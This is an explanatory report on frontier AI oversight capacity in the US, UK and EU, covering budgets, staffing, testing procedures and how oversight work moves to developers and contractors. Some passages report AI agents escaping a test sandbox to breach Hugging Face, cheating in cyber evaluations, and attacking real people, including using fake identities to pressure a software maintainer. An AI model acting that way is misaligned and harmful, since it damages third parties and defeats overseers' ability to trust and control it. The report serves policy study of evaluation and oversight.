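# Who evaluates and oversees frontier AI when civilian regulators lack capacity

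## What does overseeing a frontier AI model involve, and who can do it?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, both from 2026. Such a model can write software or help a company defend its network, and the same skills can help an attacker break into one. Private companies build these models, and since 2023 the United States, Britain and the European Union have each set up a public body to study or supervise them.

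An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. *Oversight* is the whole process, from deciding what to test for to acting on the result.

Evaluation takes money, specialist staff, access to unreleased systems and, for some risks, classified knowledge. A civilian body, meaning a public agency outside the defence and intelligence services, often lacks one or more of these. One explanation of who evaluates is that the developer, a private evaluator or a defence body (a military or intelligence agency) does the work when a civilian body can't. Another is that governments choose evaluators for political reasons, and those evaluators develop the capacity because they were chosen. Judging between these explanations requires understanding what the work involves.

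### The functions of oversight

Oversight starts with deciding how much of a dangerous ability is too much. OpenAI's own rulebook, the Preparedness Framework, includes a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), a model at that level can, given suitable tools and access, find unknown weaknesses in several well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person directing each step. OpenAI both set this threshold and judged that Astra had crossed it. Evaluators also need standards, and *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposed a European body that would publish rules for sound tests, vet outside evaluators and audit everyone's results, including those of the EU's own regulator.

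Testing includes capability tests, which measure what a model can do without safeguards, and safeguard tests, which measure whether its safeguards work. These safeguards include training that makes the model refuse, filters that block dangerous answers, and monitors that cut off suspicious use. Developers do much of this testing themselves. For example, OpenAI used automated attackers to test Astra's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals.

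Checking the developer's claims is a separate function, because much of the evidence lies outside the model. A cyber test, for example, cannot show whether a company guards its models against theft. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to see governance records, training processes and security practices, and to interview staff. They describe four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice and relies heavily on information the company chooses to provide. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, though the paper concedes that nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have some stake in the demand for audits.

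After the testing, someone decides whether to release the model, to whom, and with which features switched off. If something later goes wrong, someone has to investigate. In July 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Goyal, Cen and Ho report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions, agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could strike any non-public information from their report. The breach did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, California's law on frontier models, which defines a reportable incident narrowly, around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an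 evaluation.

The last step is publishing the findings, and the developer has most of the say here too. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) attributes this to developers holding the data, the logs and the access, which lets them largely control what gets assessed, who tests, who pays and what the public learns. The law seldom changes that. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found self-assessment in 90 of the 136 provisions it counted. Thirty allow an independent third party, and some of those leave the choice open.

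### One model, from access to decision

Before a developer releases a trained model, a government institute may want to know whether the model could carry out a cyberattack. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models but has no power to regulate them, has described its tests in enough detail to follow step by step.

A testing institute first needs access to the model, which in the United States it gets by agreement with the developer. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 notice from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI is the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed again, as CAISSI, in autumn 2026. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations,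 some on unreleased models.

The institute's needs depend on how it accesses the model. If the developer runs the model and the testers send it queries, the institute needs little hardware. If the test requires the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, the institute has to host them and protect them from theft. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), cites an estimate of 128 to 512 top-end processors for the hosting cluster, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its 2024 models. Securing the facility is harder, since it would have to withstand attack by a hostile state.

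Next, the developer reduces the model's safeguards, because a test with the filters on would mostly measure the filters. According to NIST's notice, developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. UK AISI, as a trusted testing partner, can switch off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests. If only the developer hosts the model, this step requires either the developer's consent or a law that compels it.

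Engineers then build an agent around the model, which on its own only produces text, by adding software that lets it run commands, read the output and try again. They write the instructions, supply hacking tools and put the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it away from everything else. Computer security specialists design the target. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, UK AISI describes "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and estimates that a human would need 20 hours. For some other dangers, the experts also need security clearance. A test on nuclear weapons design, for example, involves data that few people are allowed to see. CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified environments.

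UK AISI then gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at the network, each limited to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The model took over the whole network three times and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. With only ten attempts, three successes are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Mythos Preview was also still improving when it reached the token limit, so the result probably understates what it can do. An institute with less money for computing would have stopped earlier and reported weaker performance.

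A score does not show how the agent earned it, so people have to read the transcripts, the logs of everything the agent did. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a more serious problem that the institute learned of the same month. In 10 of 122 runs of a cyber challenge, with internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers off, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. One tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI's security team caught the activity through an alert about unusual network traffic, and staff reviewed the full set of runs, with automated scans and by hand, only after that. The institute partly blames its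 own set-up, including badly configured tasks and the lack of live monitoring. Safe testing takes security engineers as well as people who can judge a model's hacking.

The institute also reports the result's limits. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it network access, but that it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Such findings go out of date quickly. About a month later, AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts. With samples that small, the difference could be luck, but the newer version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which the earlier version had failed to complete.

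The last step is deciding how to act on the results. Nobody is required to act on UK AISI's findings, which the UK government describes as help for companies that want to strengthen their safeguards. OpenAI itself made the decision about Astra, announcing that it would release the model and at first limit advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers.

### Who can do which part

Six kinds of actor take part in this work. The *developer* has every kind of access and the most reason to want a good result. A *third-party evaluator* is a private company or non-profit, separate from the developer, that tests models or audits the developer's claims. One such company, Irregular, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation done with OpenAI, that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, while its predecessor solved 34.

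UK AISI and CAISI are *civilian testing institutes*. AISI argued in 2024 that state-backed evaluators have an advantage over private ones because they can bring national security knowledge to a test. A *regulator with legal powers* can demand what an institute has to ask for. The main example is the EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models from within the European Commission. The most relevant *defence body* is the US National Security Agency (NSA), because a June 2026 presidential order, EO 14409, has its director determine which models pass a classified threshold of cyber capability.

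A *legislature's watchdog* audits the government's own agencies. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) does this for Congress. The FAS memo proposes that the GAO review an enlarged CAISI after three years. The GAO would be assessing the overseers, so it would not need to test any models.

| Function | Developer | Third-party evaluator | Civilian testing institute | Regulator with legal powers | Defence body | Legislature's watchdog |
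|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards and thresholds | Yes, for its own models | Can propose | Can propose | Yes, within its statute | Yes, for classified risks | No |
| Testing capabilities | Yes | If the developer gives access | If the developer gives access | Yes, and can compel access | Yes, with access; can use secret data | No |
| Testing safeguards | Yes | If the developer gives access | If the developer gives access | Yes, and can compel access | Yes, with access | No |
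| Checking the developer's claims | Not independently | Yes, as far as the contract allows | In part | Yes, and can demand documents | In part | Checks agencies' claims |
| Deciding on release | Yes | No | No | Can restrict or forbid | Can advise | No |
| Investigating incidents | Yes, its own | By invitation | Its own; others by invitation | Yes, and can demand evidence | Where national security is at stake | Reviews how agencies responded |
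| Publishing findings | What it chooses | As the contract allows | Yes, less confidential material | Yes, less trade secrets | Little | Yes |

### The parts of capacity

Capacity is the money, staff, expertise, access and legal authority that a body has for a task. It helps to consider these separately because more of one does not always make up for a shortage of another. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how well some of them substitute for each other. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of a model's internals each could see, how many queries it could make and how much computing it could use. Queries and computing mattered more than deep access for estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people, but access was decisive for catching a developer who passes off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another. The audited models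 in both experiments were small classifiers, so the numbers will not carry over to a frontier model. Still, it is hard to see how extra money would help an auditor detect evidence that the developer had doctored and kept out of reach.

Taking part in a test does not give an institute control over it either. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the joint exercises of an international network of AI institutes. Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data, but there is no record that it ran a model. The paper gives the EU AI Office as an example of the reverse, because it ran tests that others had designed.

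UK AISI has expertise but no authority over developers. In its founding document, the UK government gave it the job of informing policy and supplying technical tools for regulation. It can switch off a company's filters only because the company lets it. If a developer refused, the institute could not compel access.

The EU AI Office is closer to the opposite case. In July, the European Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which lets it demand a model's weights, source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to stop logging what the testers do. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of an infringement. But in May, before the enforcement powers took effect, Christoph (2026) judged in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*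 that the unit responsible for the riskiest models was small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators even smaller.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to test on its behalf, which allows an authority short of expertise to bring it in from outside. Before appointing an expert, it must consider any contract the expert has had with an AI developer over at least the previous twelve months. Irregular, which recently tested Astra with OpenAI, has the skill that the AI Office is short of, but also the kind of tie that the Commission must consider.

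## How much capacity do civilian bodies have?

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has legal power over developers, and CAISI has much less money than UK AISI. The EU AI Office lacks specialists.

| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $10 million appropriated for fiscal year 2026, plus about $5 million from a loan | £66 million a year, about $89 million (June 2026) | €46.5 million, about $55 million (reported in autumn 2025) |
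| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's (mid-2026) | About 250, some 90 of them technical (August 2025); over 100 technical (March 2026) | Over 140, over 40 of them in the safety unit (2026); 38 more announced in July 2026 |
| Pay | Up to $195,200 on the general federal scale in Washington (2025); more for some senior posts | Above usual civil service pay (2025) | $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed (autumn 2025) |
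| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with five developers (May 2026) | Voluntary agreements with the major developers (March 2026) | Can demand access (since August 2026) |
| Legal power over developers | None | None | Can demand information, impose fines and restrict sales (since August 2026) |
| Published output | Over 40 evaluations completed (May 2026), but no public reports since June 2026 | Over 30 models tested (March 2026); public reports and free testing software | A code of practice, which 27 companies had signed by September 2025 |

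The staff figures cover different kinds of work. UK AISI concentrates on advanced AI, while the EU AI Office also promotes research and innovation, and the European Commission counts lawyers, economists and administrative assistants among the office's employees. The office's safety unit is the closest match to UK AISI's 100 technical staff for testing. It has just over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

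### CAISI's budget

Some reports give CAISI's annual budget as $10 million and others as $15 million. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants a much larger CAISI, attributes the difference to a loan. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026. CAISI also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal technology projects, to spend over fiscal years 2025 and 2026. Adding half the loan to the appropriation gives $15 million.

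Comparisons with Britain vary for the same reason. UK AISI's £66 million is about $89 million at the exchange rate in Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That is 5.9 times CAISI's $15 million, which fits the "almost six times" in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, and 8.9 times the $10 million appropriation alone. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies a British budget nearer $80 million if CAISI's is $10 million. A different exchange rate or rounding could explain the gap.

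The lower figure is probably more accurate for the end of 2026. The loan period ended with the fiscal year on 30 September, and ABC News was still reporting $10 million in November. The president's fiscal year 2027 budget request asks for $27 million, including $16 million for rapid testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress abroad. The administration wrote that request before Anthropic released Mythos Preview, and Congress does not have to grant it. Lawmakers have also drafted bills that would raise the budget.

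### What CAISI would need

IFP estimates that a limited CAISI would cost $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million. It started from the tasks the government has already given CAISI, mainly in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, and sorted them into four groups. It then estimated how many people each group would need, after speaking to staff at leading evaluation organisations and looking at staffing levels at similar bodies, including UK AISI.

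In the fully equipped version, developing evaluations and standards costs $24.6 million a year. Monitoring the field and running the evaluations costs $13.7 million, and sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry costs another $10.2 million. Bringing leading AI researchers into government costs $3.5 million. Support staff, overhead, outside contracts and computing make up the rest of the $84 million. The limited version would run basic evaluations on new American and foreign models and write baseline standards. It would have little time to work with industry or foreign partners, and could do little to help intelligence agencies decide what to find out about AI projects abroad.

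IFP estimates that each CAISI employee costs about $454,000 a year. It starts with a salary of $195,200, the top of the general federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8, roughly the ratio of internal operating costs to salaries at NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The result is about $350,000, which 10 per cent overhead raises to $385,000. IFP then adds 10 per cent of that sum for contracts and grants and 8 per cent for computing. At $454,000 each, $15 million would pay for about 33 people, $26 million for about 57 and $84 million for about 185. The $10 million appropriation alone would pay for 22.

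CAISI's actual headcount may differ from the number implied by IFP's prices. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. If that refers to UK AISI's 100 or so technical employees, CAISI has around 30, which is close to the implied number. If it refers to all 250 employees, CAISI could have as many as 80, and $15 million would cover fewer than half of them at IFP's prices. In that case, CAISI must be paying its people much less than IFP assumes or borrowing some of them from other agencies.

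IFP's published breakdown does not quite add up to its $84 million total. The four groups of tasks come to $52 million, enough for about 148 people at $350,000 each. IFP says it allowed for one support employee to every six to ten technical ones, which would add 15 to 25 people. With overhead, contracts and computing, a staff of that size would cost between $74 million and $79 million. To reach $84 million, CAISI would need about 37 support staff, or one for every four technical employees. IFP puts CAISI's needs at "at least" $84 million in one place and "up to" $84 million in another, so the total is best read as a rough figure.

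UK AISI spends about $89 million and has some 250 staff, which works out to about $356,000 per person, a fifth less than IFP's budget allows. IFP's cost per person therefore does not look too low, although American salaries for this work are higher. The two total budgets are close, but this is weaker support for IFP's figure than it seems, because IFP used UK AISI's staffing as one of its comparisons.

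IFP's method assumes the same salary for every post, which IFP acknowledges overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. CAISI would have to pay those researchers above the normal federal limit, which NIST has some authority to do. Even then, it could not come close to matching pay at the leading AI companies, where technical staff can easily earn more than a million dollars a year, according to Transformer.

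Computing is a bigger problem. IFP sets computing costs at 8 per cent of staff costs, or about $31,000 per employee. That comes to roughly $1 million a year on CAISI's $15 million budget and $5.7 million on the full budget. But an institute's computing needs depend less on the size of its staff than on how many models it tests, how long each attempt lasts and how often it repeats the attempts. In UK AISI's tests, Mythos Preview was still improving when it ran out of tokens. As models take on longer tasks, the cost of testing them thoroughly can rise even if staff numbers don't.

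IFP also assumes that an evaluation can run for many years before it needs a major update, which would free the engineers for other work, but UK AISI's experience suggests that updates are needed much sooner. Within about a month of the institute's first tests of Mythos Preview, a newer version of the model had completed both of its simulated networks. Once a model can complete a test reliably, engineers can no longer use the test to measure how much better the next model is, and they have to build a harder one.

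Some costs would fall on other budgets, because IFP expects CAISI to develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks with the departments of Energy and Homeland Security. The estimate has no separate line for a facility secure enough to hold a model's weights, though the Federation of American Scientists considered such a facility harder to provide than the processors. Extra funding would also leave CAISI without a legal right to see a model.

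Still, the sums are small for the US government. IFP compares $84 million to the price of one F-35A fighter jet. The United States could afford a well-equipped CAISI, so the centre's small budget, which may explain why it cannot do more, is at least partly a political choice.

### What CAISI does with its resources

CAISI signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* confirms that agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 brought the total to five developers. All five are voluntary. Later in May, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing the three new agreements without explanation.

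NIST's May figure of more than 40 evaluations counts all those CAISI had completed, whether or not it had published them. The figure is hard to compare with UK AISI's count of more than 30 models, because CAISI may have evaluated the same model several times. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

CAISI has perhaps 30 people, but it can draw on others in government. It convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts on AI and national security from across government, and evaluators from other agencies may take part in its tests. Its small staff also has many tasks besides testing models. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) lists a project with the non-profit OpenMined on evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential, another with the General Services Administration on evaluation methods, and an initiative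 on standards for AI agents. CAISI was also asking for comments on draft guidance for automated benchmark tests.

Expertise does not seem to be CAISI's main weakness. Its technical staff are widely regarded as among the best in Washington, according to Transformer. They include Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making models behave as their developers intend.

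The centre's leadership has been much less stable. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April 2026. The White House removed him four days later, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. By November CAISI still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was doing the job in addition to his own, according to ABC News.

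ABC News also reported, citing two former officials, that CAISI's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics worry that the administration could alter or tone down the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money, although a larger budget would not have kept Burns in his post.

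CAISI's findings also have little influence on decisions. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, CAISI appears to have tested the model concerned only days earlier. Transformer found that the tests had little effect on the outcome, which depended on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. No one in government or at the AI companies is legally required to act on results from CAISI or UK AISI, but UK AISI appears to have much more influence.

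### How Britain built its institute

The British government set up UK AISI in 2023 with £100 million (about $135 million at autumn 2025 exchange rates). The institute says it was designed "like a startup in the government", and its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that it had deliberately avoided much of the usual bureaucracy. By August 2025 it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them in technical roles.

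It could hire so quickly partly because it could pay more than a typical civil service job. It also accepts applicants of nearly all nationalities for many technical posts. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team and now also advises the prime minister on AI.

The institute offers researchers resources as well as salaries. AISI says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing and can distribute more than £15 million in research grants. It also has access to leading models before their release. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that UK AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have had early access to Mythos and Fable.

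UK AISI's funding has lasted, too. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article from September 2026, reports that the institute received £240 million from the government in 2025, enough for about three and a half years at £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That would cover nearly two years' spending at the current rate, although the government may spread it over a longer period. The same government budget put £40 million into a new National Agentic Security Unit, which Professional Security's *Budget comments* describes as a body to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, so Britain will not rely on UK AISI alone to investigate them.

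UK AISI also has close ties to the intelligence services. Adam Beaumont, who was appointed interim director in September 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. By November 2026 the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. Britain has therefore brought intelligence expertise into a civilian institute without handing the testing to an intelligence agency.

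This closeness may have affected what the institute studies. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. But the institute still studies questions beyond security in the narrow sense, including whether AI systems can manipulate people, whether humans can control systems that do not fully share their aims, and how society might adapt as AI spreads.

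### What UK AISI has found

UK AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by March 2026, according to DSIT (2026), the government department that houses it. Some of the results appear in system cards, the technical reports that developers publish with new models. Transformer notes that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may still have found some, because it tests some models in classified settings and developers choose what to put in a system card.

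Other studies cover many models. In one, the AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of closed models, which only the developer can run. It found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a developer restricts a closed model because of its hacking skills, similar skills may therefore be available to anyone in less than a year.

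UK AISI has also run large experiments on how AI models persuade people and published the results in *Science*. It gives away Inspect, the software it uses to build and run evaluations. Regulators and smaller institutes could use Inspect instead of building their own software, although they would still need access to the models.

The institute issued its most prominent warning in November 2026, in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, de Zoete and Burnikell told the prime minister that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that they saw no reliable evidence these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They also believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities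 could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. This is a judgement about where the field is heading rather than the result of any one test, so it deserves less confidence than the measurements. But the institute could put it directly to the prime minister, and the government published it.

Burnham responded by giving the institute more to do. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says it will publish details of new international standards for discussion, and that the government is offering its expertise to AI companies and other countries. He did not announce a power to compel developers to cooperate. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, had already described the institute in October as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew louder. The institute depends on the companies' goodwill, which gives it a reason to avoid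 antagonising them.

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has legal power, so legal power cannot explain why UK AISI has more influence. UK AISI has more money, but it has also had direct access to the prime minister and the freedom to publish, so a bigger budget for CAISI would close only part of the gap.

### The EU AI Office's staff

The EU AI Office has had the reverse problem. It opened in 2024 with a law to enforce, and the Commission planned for it to have more than 140 employees from the start (Law Society of Ireland, *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*, 2024). It had just over 125 in autumn 2025 and passed 140 only later. By then it had well over 100 separate responsibilities, many of them unrelated to testing frontier models.

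Transformer reports that the European Commission's job advertisements offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year. EU staff pay little tax, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said the salaries would be good in almost any other sector. But they are not competitive with pay at AI companies, and rigid pay scales leave the Commission little room to offer more.

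Recruitment also takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Employees must be EU citizens, which rules out much of the world's AI talent, and there is informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Many European specialists have moved to the United States for higher pay, and others prefer cities such as London, Paris or Amsterdam to Brussels. In autumn 2025 the safety unit still had no head and the office had no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed in December 2024. At least two of the office's employees left for UK AISI in 2025.

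The office also seems to have had less money. Transformer cites a figure of €46.5 million (about $55 million), less than half of what UK AISI received at its founding, though a founding grant may not represent an annual budget. A much larger budget would still not have removed the citizenship rule or the slow procedures. Britain hired from the same small group of specialists faster, partly because it freed its institute from such constraints. The EU's staff shortage is therefore partly a result of its own rules, which the office cannot change.

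The office did attract some strong researchers, including Jan Brauner from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from UK AISI. On 31 July 2026, shortly before the office's enforcement powers were due to take effect, the Commission announced 38 additional staff to monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). If those posts come on top of the earlier 140, the office has about 180 people. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had argued in 2024 that the compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200.

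The same month, the European Commission (2026) invited applications for contract staff, mainly for the same two units. The first contract lasts one year, and staff can stay for at most six years. Short contracts let the office adjust its skills as the technology changes, but a specialist who can't expect a permanent job has less reason to leave a well-paid one. When staff leave, they will also take with them what they have learned about the developers' systems.

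### How the EU AI Office uses its powers and contractors

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand access to a model, interview a company's staff during an investigation, impose fines and cut a company off from the EU market. It has also opened a confidential channel for employees of AI companies to report wrongdoing. Information from inside a company can partly make up for a shortage of testers by helping investigators decide where to look, but someone with technical knowledge still has to judge whether a tip is right.

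For some of that technical work, the office turns to contractors. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* describes a call for bids in six parts. Five cover particular risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- cyberattacks
- loss of control over AI systems
- harmful manipulation
- wider damage to society, including to democratic processes

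For each of the five areas, the contractor models how harm could occur, builds evaluation tools, gives technical support for audits and continues to analyse the risk. The sixth part supports evaluations of AI agents across all of them.

This arrangement lets the office obtain specialised skills without hiring a permanent employee for each one, but the €9 million is modest. Divided evenly, it comes to €1.5 million for each part, which would pay for about four people for a year at IFP's American prices, or somewhat more at European salaries.

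The office also needs enough expertise to judge its contractors' work. If a contractor designs a test for biological weapons risk and the model passes, an official has to decide whether the model is safe or the test was too easy. Contractors can supply the evidence, but the Commission is responsible for that decision and has to defend it if the company challenges a fine.

According to Forkast, a trade news site, the office sent formal requests for information on 29 August to more than 30 providers of general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and had imposed no fines by early September. The requests covered copyright and transparency as well as safety and security. If Forkast's count is right, the safety unit had little more than one person per company whose answers it might have to check.

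## Why does oversight move when an agency cannot do it?

An agency with about one specialist for each company it supervises cannot test every model itself, so other people do some of the work and some is never done. Work moves out of a civilian agency in five main ways, and each tends to result from a different shortage.

### Five ways the work moves

Formal delegation begins when an agency has legal authority for a task but too few staff to do all of it. The agency assigns part of the task to someone else and stays answerable for the result. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of radio devices in the United States. Companies sell too many kinds for a public body to examine each one, so private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks the auditors. In aviation, the regulator delegates part of the work to the manufacturers.

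When no public body has the authority or access to test a model, the work stays with the developer by default, without anyone deciding that it should, because the developer's own test is the only one. Companies controlled the stage before release almost entirely until CAISI's agreements of May 2026, according to Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. Those agreements are voluntary, and so is the safety pact under which President Trump asked companies in September for "tremendous self-policing". His administration has not explained how it will monitor the pact, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In car safety, by contrast, a federal agency crashes the cars itself and shares the data with the public.

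A developer may run the tests under either delegation or default. An agency that has delegated the tests can take them back if the developer does them badly, but under default the agency never had that task.

A president or legislature can also reassign the task to a different public body, usually because the first one lacks legal authority or access to secrets. For example, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the text of EO 14409, puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian agency that helps defend government networks) in charge of designing classified tests of cyber capability. They must consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency, but NIST does not share the lead. The NSA's director then determines which models pass the threshold, after consulting a list of officials that does not include NIST.

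*US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the administration had settled the details of the tests by 3 August, though a White House official did not immediately say how the government would report the results. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) points out that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear which organisations should do technical work such as building the benchmark. An order without new money favours agencies that already have large budgets.

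Contracting out suits an agency that has some money but cannot hire the experts it needs, as with the EU AI Office's €9 million tender. A research partnership can provide similar help without a purchase. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that have both harmless and harmful uses. Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, built the set with CAISI. Scale ran about 30 models on it and found that they usually answered even when they had recognised the possible harm. The partnership gave CAISI a test that it could not easily have built with its own staff, and Scale gained experience in building and running it.

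Finally, oversight moves when an agency's staff leave for employers that pay more. The agency keeps its formal task, so outsiders may not notice the change. The people who can do the work now do it for a developer, a private evaluator or another government. For example, two employees of the EU AI Office left for UK AISI. People also move in the other direction, but a low-paying agency has to rely on people who are willing to earn less.

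### How the move reinforces itself

Suppose an agency has nobody who can build a hacking test, so it pays a company to build one. The company's engineers set up the simulated network, read the logs and learn how models cheat. A year later, the agency needs a harder test. The company has the experience, the data from the previous round and a team ready to start, so it wins the next contract. Meanwhile, the agency has spent its money on contracts instead of hiring testers, and after a few rounds it may have nobody left who can judge the company's work.

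In *Contracting Fairness*, testimony to a committee of the US Congress, public policy professor Kettl (2016) warned that relying heavily on contractors for long-term work could erode the government's own capacity. He doesn't oppose contracting, but he argues that the government has to be a "smart buyer" that specifies clearly what it wants, chooses good suppliers and checks what they deliver. These tasks take skilled employees, and Kettl wanted the government to hire them before it increased its use of contractors. An agency that contracts out a test because it lacks experts is therefore short of the people it needs to manage the contract.

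Kettl gives the example of background checks on government employees. The government paid a private company partly according to how many security clearances it approved, which gave the company a reason to rush. Investigators later found that it had certified checks as complete when they were not. It had cleared Edward Snowden, who later leaked classified NSA documents. An AI evaluator that earns a fee for each completed test would have a similar reason to rush, and a buyer who could not read the logs would struggle to notice that it had.

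Kettl argued in *Sharing Power* (1993) that the problems of contracting grow as markets become less competitive. Few organisations can test frontier models, and those that can need the developers' permission, so an agency unhappy with its evaluator may have few alternatives.

Agencies can avoid this loop. Over 25 years, 24 areas came off the Government Accountability Office's list of federal programmes most prone to fraud, waste and mismanagement, and Kettl judged that stronger contract management had been essential in half of those cases. Stein and colleagues also describe agencies that learned from their access to companies, including in aviation and in the computer security of nuclear plants. Over time, these agencies learned how to do the audits themselves and could write more standardised rules, which then let private auditors take over some of the work.

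Without that access, the public depends on what private organizations choose to share. Stein and colleagues cite oil companies that did not share their research on climate change and the auditors who withheld information in the scandal at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

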